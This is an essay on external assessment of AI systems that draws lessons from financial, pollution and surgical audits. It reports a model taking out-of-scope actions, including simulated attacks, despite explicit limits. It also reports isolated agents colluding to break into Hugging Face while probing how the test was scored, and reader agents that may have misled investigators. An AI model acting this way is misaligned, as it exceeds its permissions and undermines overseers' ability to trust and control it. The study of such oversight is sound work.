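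Developers sometimes publish worrying test results and release the model anyway. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* describes AISI's finding that, in a minority of cases, the model took actions outside its task, including simulated attacks on software that others depend on, even when testers had made the limits explicit. Releasing the model may have been reasonable, since a system can have a known flaw and adequate safeguards. But if nobody decides in advance which results would delay a launch, it is hard to say afterwards that a test could have delayed it.

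Developers can also decline to be tested. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026), drawing on *Financial Times* reporting, says that in September 2026 Anthropic did not let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. AISI had tested earlier Anthropic models. An expert quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said evaluators put up with short windows and limited access because companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side".

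These evaluations do well on competence, since many of them found serious problems. They do less well on scope, which the developer or the schedule often determines. They do worst on the fourth test, because none of these evaluators had the power to delay a launch. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for such work, so the pressure comes from the developer's control over time and access rather than from a fee.

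### What the EU's Code of Practice asks for

The European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter commit to having independent external evaluators test their most capable models.

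The Code describes at least 20 business days for testing as appropriate for most of the serious risks it covers and most evaluation methods. METR first got access to GPT-5 about that long before the launch, though its evaluation took only three weeks. All the other tests in the table were much shorter.

According to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, the Code also lets a developer skip outside evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

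Both exemptions have a sensible purpose. A minor update probably doesn't need a month of fresh testing, and a developer can't hire experts if none are available. But under the first exemption, similarity depends partly on benchmark scores, and two models with the same scores can behave differently in situations that no benchmark covers. Finding those differences is often the outside evaluator's job. The second exemption matters most while evaluators are scarce, which is also when demand for them is growing fastest. The Code will do more for the quality of testing if the Commission asks developers to show how early they started looking for evaluators.

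### An investigation without a template

In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, to investigate the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and methods. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

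The three investigators first spent two days at OpenAI's offices with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI invited them back for two more days after they questioned how it had assembled the data, and for another two after they noted that the data was incomplete. On the last visit they got a much broader set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts.

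The investigators then checked how complete the new data was. They tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in their transcripts, and estimated from the results that those agents had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers, and substantially expanded and revised their report after each return visit. Few checklists would require investigators to question the client's files, and a report based on only the first 285 transcripts would have looked just as finished.

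The investigation was still tightly limited. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The investigators could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad terms of the engagement, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. The investigators say it redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

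The amount of material also limited the investigation. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. Two million tokens are roughly 1.5 million words, which would take a person 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The investigators therefore had AI agents do much of the reading, which used about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents under investigation. They made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators could not rule out that some of the agents doing the reading had misled them on purpose.

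Commenters on the forum LessWrong criticised the terms of the investigation described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* more than the work itself. One wrote that the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow. Another objected to calling the report independent when OpenAI could redact it and refuse to invite anyone next time. This commenter wanted something closer to the access that American air-crash investigators have. Others replied that OpenAI had twice let the team return for more data, and that the result was much better than having only the company's own account.

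The critics are right about independence, and the investigators partly concede the point. They wrote that they knew they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. But the investigation was plainly substantive. The investigators were experts who fitted their methods to the incident and uncovered serious misbehaviour. It is less clear what their work changed. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the investigation informed the company's own analysis, but the investigators did not see that report before publication and had no mandate to judge the remedies in it.

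## How much of an AI evaluation can be templated or automated?

Few clients could pay for an inquiry like the one into the Hugging Face break-in, and a pharmacy chatbot doesn't need one. As the industry grows, assessors will do most of their work with reused forms, test sets and software. This will improve some parts of an evaluation but remove from others the step that would have found a fault.

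### Six steps of an evaluation

An evaluation starts with a threat model, a list of the ways a system could seriously harm someone. The assessor then designs tests for those harms, runs them, grades the answers and interprets the results. Finally, somebody decides what to do based on the results.

| Step | What a standard form adds | What the assessor still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A reminder of common harms, such as privacy leaks | Harms peculiar to this system, such as a daily dose of methotrexate |
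| Test design | Proven questions, and rules for how many to ask | Tests for the peculiar harms |
| Running | The same version, settings and repeats every time | Very little |
| Grading | Written criteria and worked examples | Expertise, for answers that the criteria did not foresee |
| Interpretation | A reminder to state limits and uncertainty | An explanation of strange results |
| Decision | A threshold agreed before testing | Someone with the authority to enforce it |

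A standard form helps most with running the tests, which is also the easiest step to send offshore. Two competent teams should run the same tests the same way, and any difference in how they do it is probably a mistake.

Templating harms the threat model most. If the threat model omits methotrexate, the evaluation will miss that danger, however well it is run and graded. An assessor can reduce this risk by having pharmacists write their own list of dangers before they see the standard one, then using the standard list to check for anything they forgot.

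Whether a template can capture the interpretation of a result depends on how the form is written. METR's three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities would not fit on a form with a single box for the result, but they would fit on a form with a question about which assumptions change the answer.

A template helps with the launch decision more than one might expect. Before testing starts, a one-page form could require the pharmacy chain to name the person who can delay the launch and the results that would lead them to do so. Most of the outside tests of frontier models had nothing like this.

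### The case for standard forms

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that one-off assessments can find many of the same problems as standardised ones, but argue that a standard process also gives everyone consistent expectations and makes systems comparable. A hospital group choosing between a dozen medical chatbots learns little from reports that each measured something different. Many organisations also lack the staff to design their own assessments. But when Kim and colleagues tried their kit, they found that assessors needed some flexibility and the timing of the work mattered.

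Forms also save money. Suppose a good set of tests for medicine chatbots costs $60,000 to write and $500 to run. One client would pay $60,500 for it, but 100 clients could share it for $1,100 each. That makes thorough work more competitive with superficial work. However, developers may eventually tune their chatbots to a widely used test, so the assessor would have to keep replacing some of the questions.

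Financial auditing offers some evidence that standard forms are associated with better work. In 2024, PCAOB staff interviewed people at the six largest American audit firms and learned that two had centralised and standardised their work several years earlier, while the other four were still catching up. The staff concluded that the more standardised firms "appear to have" fewer deficient audits. People at one of the other four firms blamed its rise in deficiencies partly on the freedom audit teams had in documenting their work.

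This is a correlation among six firms. The staff also noticed that the firms with the lowest deficiency rates had the highest share of interviewees who had started their careers there. A sample this small can't show which of the two differences mattered, or whether well-run firms just tend to have both.

As well as standard templates, both of the better firms had a national group that audit teams could consult on difficult questions. One let auditors at any level ask an expert without charging the time to a client, which interviewees there said removed the stigma of asking. At other firms, teams used templates inconsistently when the firm's policy was unclear or left the choice to them. One leader warned that introducing so many new templates at once could do harm before it did any good.

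### Surgical checklists in eight cities and in Ontario

Surgery provides a better test of whether a form works, because researchers can count deaths and complications. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) describes a study in which eight hospitals in eight countries introduced a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization (WHO). The surgical team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. They confirm who the patient is, which operation they are doing and whether the patient has had antibiotics. They also introduce themselves by name, and the surgeon describes the critical steps.

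The results were so good that health authorities quickly adopted the checklist. Ontario's government made hospitals publicly report how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with those in three months afterwards.

| | Eight cities | Ontario |
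|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Patients or operations before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Patients or operations after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) |
| Introduction | Local leader, feedback on weak points, training and a visit from the researchers | Public reporting, with no formal team training required |

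One explanation is that many surgical teams in Ontario ticked the boxes without doing the steps on the checklist. Hospitals there reported using it in at least 98% of operations from July 2010. In *When checklists work and when they don't*, the surgeon Atul Gawande, whose research group helped develop the checklist, replies that such reports are almost worthless. He points to Britain, where nearly all hospitals said they had adopted the checklist, but observers saw teams follow its critical elements in only 9% of cases. Even in the eight-city study, with its training and support, teams took all six of the safety steps the researchers tracked for only 56.7% of patients, up from 34.2%.

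Gawande also argues, with some justification, that the Ontario study was too small to detect a benefit. The estimated odds of death fell by 9%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. That interval rules out a drop close to the halving of deaths in the eight cities, but it is compatible with the 18% fall that Gawande cites from 74 American veterans' hospitals, where teams had a day of training.

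The eight-city study may also have exaggerated the benefit. In a reply to their critics, *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach and colleagues note that few people considered this possibility. Neither study assigned the checklist at random, and staff who know that researchers are watching may take more care. One of the eight hospitals was already taking all six steps for 94% of patients, and although that share did not change, its complication rate fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The introductions and briefings may have caused this drop, but so may the extra attention. However, Haynes and colleagues found that having a data collector in the operating room did not explain the overall improvement.

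Ontario also had less room to improve, because its death rate was already half that of the eight hospitals and about 61% of its patients did not stay overnight. In the earlier study's four hospitals in rich countries, the fall in the death rate from 0.9% to 0.6% was not statistically significant either.

Later research supports the checklist, with reservations. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) introduced it in random order across five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, but the overall fall in deaths was not statistically significant. *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality* (2019) further analysed one of those hospitals and found that surgical infections fell from 7.4% to 3.6% when teams completed all three parts of the checklist. However, teams may skip the checklist most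 often in emergencies, so comparing well-documented operations with the rest can make it look more effective than it is. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found mixed results.

A checklist can accompany large improvements across a whole country, as it did in Scotland. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, another review, describes a study of millions of hospital admissions there that linked the checklist to a 36.6% relative fall in surgical deaths. Patients who did not have surgery saw no such improvement. According to Gawande, Scotland spent several years on the project, with a local champion at every hospital and continuous monitoring. The checklist was part of a wider safety programme, so the whole fall can't be attributed to it.

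The checklist probably helps teams that really use it, though by less than the first study suggested. The number of completed forms is poor evidence of use. A regulator that counts how many AI assessors have filled in a standard template could easily get a figure like Ontario's 98% without learning how many of them really used it.

The content of the form also matters. Several items on the surgical checklist require people to share what only they know, such as what the surgeon is worried about. An AI assessor's form could include similar questions, such as which mistake could kill a user and which expert said so. These are harder to answer without thinking than whether the company has an AI policy.

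### What 3,000 clean answers prove

Suppose an assessor puts 3,000 medicine questions to the chatbot and gets no dangerous answers. The chatbot may still give one occasionally. If it fails on a share p of such questions, and the questions are independent, the chance of a completely clean run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time is given by

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

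The assessor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. If customers ask 100,000 such questions a month, up to about 100 of the answers could still be dangerous.

But few assessors write 3,000 separate questions. It is much cheaper to write 100 templates and have software make 30 variants of each, by changing the customer's age or the name of the drug, for example. A chatbot that handles one variant well will probably handle the others well too, so the later variants reveal less than the first. The standard correction is

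effective sample = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of prompts, m is the number of variants per template, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. A correlation of 0 means that the variants are as informative as unrelated questions, and 1 means that they all pass or fail together. With 30 variants and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 prompts are worth only 3,000 ÷ 15.5, or about 194 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 1.5%.

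| How the 3,000 prompts are made | Correlation | Effective sample | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 independent questions | 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 templates, 3 variants each | 0.5 | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 100 templates, 30 variants each | 0.5 | 194 | 1.5% |
| 100 templates, 30 variants each | 1 | 100 | 3% |
| 10 templates, 300 variants each | 0.5 | 20 | 14% |

All five reports could truthfully state that the chatbot passed 3,000 out of 3,000 tests, so a reader can't tell them apart without knowing the number of templates. The correlation is harder to determine because a run without failures contains no information about whether failures cluster. The assessor has to estimate it from earlier versions or similar systems that did fail, or assume a high value to be safe.

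The limit also applies only to the kind of question the assessor asked. If none of the templates mentions methotrexate, or all of them are in English, even the best row of the table doesn't show how the model would respond to a Polish customer who takes methotrexate daily. Models may also behave differently when tested, and a larger sample doesn't correct for that.

### Automated red-teaming

In automated red-teaming, one AI model writes messages meant to make the system fail, a second grades the replies, and the first uses the grades to decide what to try next. The specialist in the opening section's example needed 300 hours of human conversation in three languages. Software could hold those conversations overnight for a small fraction of the cost and would spare people some of the distress of writing harmful messages all day.

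Automation is better at finding faults than at showing that there are none. If the software gets the chatbot to recommend a lethal dose, and a pharmacist confirms it, the assessor has found a fault, no matter how many similar attempts failed. A clean result has to be corrected for correlation, as with the templates. If 50,000 attempts are variations on 50 ideas, and results from the same idea have a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much evidence as 100 independent attempts.

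Red-teaming software also needs to detect when an attack has succeeded. In computer security this is often easy, because the software can check whether the attacker got into the system. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues in which teams of AI agents exploited real, previously unknown software flaws substantially more often than single agents did. Bad medical advice is harder to detect. If a reply leaves out a warning and the grading model doesn't flag it, the software will record a failed attempt and try something else.

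If software writes the variations, human testers can look for new test ideas instead of writing the fortieth version of a question about methotrexate. An assessor who replaces the testers completely will get many more conversations, but may not find any new kinds of fault.

### AI graders

AI models can also grade the answers to a fixed test. They are cheap, can apply the same written criteria to every answer, and have no financial incentive to skim, unlike human graders paid per answer. An assessor who uses one should report how often it agrees with experts, but a high rate of agreement can be misleading when dangerous answers are rare.

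Suppose an AI grader catches three of the seven dangerous answers in the 60 methotrexate conversations and wrongly flags one safe answer. It agrees with the pharmacist on 55 of the 60, or 92%, although it misses four of the seven answers that could kill someone. Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for agreement by chance, is only 0.50. The assessor should report the share of dangerous answers that the grader catches, which here is 43%.

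A clean result is also weaker evidence when the grader misses failures. If the grader catches only 43% of dangerous answers, the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.23% for 3,000 independent prompts and from 1.5% to 3.6% for 100 templates. These higher limits assume that the grader misses dangerous answers at random. If it always overlooks missing warnings, a clean run provides no evidence about them.

The research group Epoch AI has compared AI models' work with its own employees' work, grading it by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. But on tasks from Epoch's own work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The benchmarks did not show a difference that was obvious to people who knew the job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026),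 which covers an earlier round of tests, explains that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on them.

Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Those were research tasks, but a similar bias could affect an assessment that uses the same model to run the chatbot and to grade it. If the model fails to identify a daily dose as dangerous, it may recommend that dose as the chatbot and mark that answer as correct as the grader. Grading with a different model may help, though two models can miss the same error.

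Combining an AI grader with an expert costs much less than using the expert alone. Suppose the chain wants to check 10,000 real conversations. At the earlier rate of $10 a conversation, having a pharmacist read them all would cost $100,000. If an AI grader read them first and flagged 300 as suspicious, the pharmacist could read those 300 and a random 500 of the other 9,700 for $8,000.

The random sample is essential because it measures what the grader misses. If the pharmacist finds five dangerous answers among the 500, there are probably about 97 among the 9,700. If the pharmacist finds none, there could still be up to about 58, by the same calculation as for the clean test. If the pharmacist reads only the flagged conversations, the assessor will learn how often the grader raises false alarms but not how often it misses dangerous answers.

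### AI agents as assessors

An AI agent could in principle carry out all six steps, from drawing up the threat model to recommending a decision. Agents already do some of this work. For example, they did most of the reading for the Hugging Face investigation.

Hong tested six models, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. These are serious weaknesses in an assessor. A threat model made of existing ideas is likely to resemble the stock list of prompts. The Hugging Face investigators went back to OpenAI for more transcripts, which an assessor who relied on a first attempt would not have done.

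Epoch's tasks included graphic design and planning research projects, so they are only a rough guide to assurance work. The models are also improving quickly. The leading models averaged 65% in the round that Hong and colleagues reported in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% a month later. An assessor who decides today which steps need a person will probably have to revisit that decision within months.

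A team of agents can make up for a single agent's weaknesses by having separate agents design tests, run them, grade the answers and check each other's work. But Srinivasan and colleagues found that such teams can neglect safety in ways that a single agent wouldn't. They asked AI agents to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. No solution could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

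In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that used the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the team's software detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and 1 and 5 points for the remaining two. On another task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, so testing a model on its own doesn't show how a team of its copies will behave.

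Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test whether the finished software was safe, and more likely to ignore problems they found, explain them away or treat them as somebody else's. Users often want agents to stick to their assigned tasks, but here it meant that no agent took responsibility for patient safety. The evidence for this explanation comes partly from an AI grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read the agents' transcripts.

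The agents did not reliably close the gap by reviewing each other's work, even when instructed to consider the safety of the whole system, or by talking in a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to write down the safety requirements and make one agent the safety lead, responsible for the finished product and free to change any part of it.

A team of AI assessors could fail in the same way as these software development teams. One agent might write good questions about dosage, another run them correctly and a third grade them by the stated criteria, while none checks whether the threat model left out the most dangerous drug. Adding reviewers might not help if each reviews only one step. The remedy resembles the lead auditor Brundage and colleagues recommend for human teams that subcontract their work. For the chatbot, that lead could be a pharmacist who sees the work at every step and can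 have the agents revise the threat model.

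## Does it help to change who chooses and pays the assessor?

A pharmacist with full authority over the chatbot's assessment may still soften her findings if her firm depends on the pharmacy chain for its next contract. One remedy is to have someone other than the company under assessment choose the assessor, pay her, or both. The best test of this idea so far comes from pollution audits in India.

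### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an audit system that began in the state of Gujarat in 1996. Factories with high pollution potential had to submit an audit every year. Most factories in the class studied chose and paid a private firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent the readings to the factory and the state regulator.

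The formal rules were strict. Each four-person team needed degrees in relevant sciences and had to renew its certification every two years. An audit firm could visit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors presumably skipped some measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

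Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for two years at 233 of 473 factories, selected at random. The other 240 carried on as before. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
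4. In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of factories under the old system. Auditors there reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of their particulate readings as just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit.

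The reform cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the factories the researchers had assigned to them. The reform therefore changed how auditors behaved, rather than just attracting more honest ones. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still put 39% of their particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

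About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed factories than at the others. The dirtiest factories made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator enforced the limit. It rarely threatened to close a factory or had its electricity cut off for readings slightly over the limit, but these two penalties made up more than 70% of the actions it took over readings above ten times the limit. Accurate audits seem to have reduced pollution mainly at factories that expected the regulator to act on them.

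The size of the reduction depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't separate the effects of the reforms, because every reformed factory got all of them. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. An auditor who got a higher fee without rechecks could keep the extra money or share it with the factory. If factories had still chosen their auditors, auditors would still have benefited from a reputation for leniency, despite the rechecks. An auditor assigned at random and paid 24,000 rupees could not have afforded to take the measurements.

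Reported pollution at the reformed factories jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, though something else may have changed at the same time. Auditors whose readings the colleges had recently rechecked also became more accurate at factories under the old system, perhaps because they realised rechecks could happen there too.

A reform in Italy comes closer to testing only the effect of who chooses the auditor. Mayors used to choose the accountants who audited their towns' budgets, until a 2011 law replaced this with a random draw. Each town switched when its current auditor's term ended, between late 2012 and 2015, and the rules on pay did not change. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, used a sample of 5,603 towns to compare those that had switched with those that had not yet. After the switch, towns spent 9% more on repaying debt and their net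 budget surplus rose by 8%. They paid for this by collecting more property tax, mainly on buildings that had previously gone untaxed, and did not cut spending.

Even this reform changed several things at once. Before it, 57% of auditors were reappointed for a second term, and the draw almost ended reappointment. It also brought in almost 14,000 new auditors, about 60% of the pool, and these newcomers accounted for most of the improvement in small towns. But larger towns, which had to use auditors who had audited a town before, also improved. The study measured the towns' finances, not the accuracy of the audits, and Italian auditors advise on budgets as well as checking them. The study is still good evidence that taking the choice of auditor away from the client can help, even if the fee stays the same.

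### Audits of suppliers' factories

Clothing, toy and electronics brands commonly have auditors check their suppliers for child labour, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits. These audits can fail badly. In 2012, weeks after auditors certified working conditions at a factory in Pakistan, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked exits.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all conducted by one large audit firm. The average audit recorded about 6.5 violations.

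| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, not the brand | 0.6 fewer |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The team's best-trained member had taken one more course | 0.14 more |
| The team's longest-serving member had more experience | More, but by less with each extra year |
| Someone on the team had a graduate degree | No significant difference |
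| The team was all women, not all men | 0.35 more |
| The team included both men and women, not only men | Nearly 0.5 more |

These are correlations, because nobody assigned the auditors or the payer at random. Short and colleagues did compare audits of the same factory at different times and adjust for things like team size. The brand also nearly always decided who would pay, so a supplier that expected a bad result could not easily arrange to pay for a lenient audit. But nobody re-measured the factories, so a team that recorded more violations may have been more accurate or just fussier.

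Auditors recorded about 8% fewer violations when the supplier paid, a much smaller gap than the one between auditors' reports and the truth in Gujarat. The two studies measure different things, but the gap may be smaller because the brand had usually ordered the audit even when the supplier paid, so the audit firm still had to satisfy the brand. If so, who pays the auditor matters less than who decides whether the auditor gets more work. Training may matter as much as payment, since seven extra courses were associated with about one more recorded violation.

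### Five arrangements for AI

An AI developer, or a company like the pharmacy chain that deploys a model, could get its assessor in at least five ways.

| Arrangement | Who gains from a thorough result | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The client chooses and pays | A client that wants to find faults before its users do | The client picks a lenient assessor |
| The client pays, but a regulator assigns the assessor | A regulator that intends to act on the findings | The fee is too low for real testing, or the assessor doesn't know the field |
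| A levy on the industry funds a pool | Careful companies, because outsiders can believe their good results | The body that runs the pool favours the largest contributors |
| A customer or insurer pays | The payer, if it would bear the cost of a failure | Customers wait for each other to pay, or the insurer excludes the risk |
| A public body does the testing | The public, and officials who would get the blame for an accident | The body lacks staff, money or access, or ministers want good news |

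Brundage and colleagues discuss most of the alternatives to client payment. They don't recommend any model yet, but they think funding by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention. They note that philanthropy already pays for part of the work. It frees assessors from needing the client's money, but donors have interests too. For example, Brundage discloses in *The Launch of AVERI* that AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of frontier AI, gets money from an AI insurance business and from current and former employees of frontier developers. No donor provides most of its funding.

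Having a regulator assign assessors would do the most to stop clients from seeking out lenient ones. Suppose ten firms assess chatbots, one of them is lenient, and 40 of every 100 clients want only the certificate. If clients choose, those 40 hire the lenient firm, which also gets about six of the other 60 by chance, for a total of 46. If a regulator assigns firms at random, the lenient firm gets ten of the 100.

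But a careful firm also gets ten jobs, and spends more on each. In the earlier example, assigning assessors would remove the $60,000 expected cost of offending the client but not the $180,000 a firm saves by doing thin work, so somebody still has to check the work.

Checking an assessor's work is harder for AI than for pollution. A second team can sample the same chimney ten days later or put the same questions to the same version of a chatbot, but it can't so easily measure whether the assessor chose the right questions. A bonus for agreeing with the second team could do harm, because an assessor who discovered the methotrexate problem would lose money if the second team had missed it.

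A small levy on developers could raise a lot of money. In an invented example, a 0.1% levy on combined annual revenue of $100 billion would raise $100 million a year, enough for 20 audits at $5 million each. But pooling the money changes little if each developer can still spend its share on an assessor of its choice.

Customers have good reason to want an accurate assessment, but each would prefer that another customer pay for it. A hospital group that wants a medical chatbot assessed, for example, would rather read a report that one of a hundred other hospitals paid for. The hospitals could share the cost through a buyers' group, much as several brands could use one brand's audit of a factory.

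Public testing avoids fees but needs a steady budget. Britain's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. Other public bodies are understaffed. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that 5,671 of the 11,562 approved posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant in March 2025. The Indian government turned to private auditors partly to make up for the shortage.

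### Is there anyone to assign?

Random assignment needs a list of competent assessors, and that list would be short for frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety evaluation of these models. Apollo Research had about 15 to 20 staff and METR between 21 and 50. Rules against conflicts of interest would shorten the list further, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them.

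Better terms can attract more assessors. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the reformed system than it had room for, probably because it paid well. The thousands of newcomers in Italy suggest that mayors' habit of hiring people they knew had kept others out. But those newcomers were already qualified accountants, and AI has no comparable pool of qualified assessors. For now, random assignment looks more practical for assessing hiring tools and customer chatbots than for assessing the most advanced models, where a regulator might have only three or four firms to choose from.

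An assessor drawn at random might also know nothing about medicines, so the regulator could limit the draw for the chatbot to firms with a clinical pharmacist. Italy similarly requires auditors of larger towns to have more experience, and Vannutelli found that the reform's benefits increased with the auditors' expertise.

Knowledge of a particular client is harder to replace. An assessor who has spent months learning how a developer trains its models will work faster the following year. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases, and Italian auditors serve three-year terms. But long relationships have a drawback, since returning auditors in Short and colleagues' study recorded slightly fewer violations.

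### Secrets and capture

Developers will object to showing their secrets to a firm they didn't choose, especially one that also works for a rival. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the developer's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The Italian system is also a model for allowing objections without letting developers choose their assessor. A computer draws three names for each post, and the town must appoint the first person who is eligible and willing. A developer could likewise reject an assessor with a proven conflict of interest, but would then have to accept the next name on the list.

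The most serious objection is that the body that controls the list of assessors can control the result. A developer that can't choose its own assessor has more reason to lobby that body. A public, computerised draw makes it hard to steer a particular assignment, but the body could still keep strict firms off the list or set a fee too low for thorough work. The people who recheck the assessors' work could also be captured. Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the colleges might have begun colluding with the auditors.

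Political pressure can also undo a reform that works. In December 2019, in negotiations with the national government, Italy's large towns won back the power to choose the heads of their audit committees.

### Who has adopted these designs?

Gujarat's regulator approved a permanent version of the reform in 2012 and put it into practice in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the experiment. The permanent version included random assignment, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the economists' research network, J-PAL, also credits the experiment with the change.

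India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 go less far. According to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*, projects will be randomly assigned to auditors, who cannot take on projects where they have previously consulted. But Mongabay India reports that companies can also hire auditors themselves, and that the rules leave fees to later government guidelines. It quotes Debadityo Sinha of Vidhi Legal warning that the new agency in charge of auditors could become "pliant to industry or government pressures" if it is not independent.

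Recent AI arrangements have mostly tightened the conditions on auditors but still let the client choose them. The Illinois law of July 2026 forbids payment that depends on the result, but the developer still hires the auditor. Anthropic and Accenture are paying for their embedded evaluators. California's SB 813 may offer the easiest route to assigning auditors at random, because it will give the state a list of approved verifiers that a regulator could draw from.

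## How can shallow assessments be detected and penalised?

Even an assessor assigned at random and paid a fair fee can save money by doing less, so someone has to check the work and penalise assessors who do it badly. Financial auditing provides the best evidence on whether such checks improve the work itself or only the paperwork.

### Does inspection improve audits?

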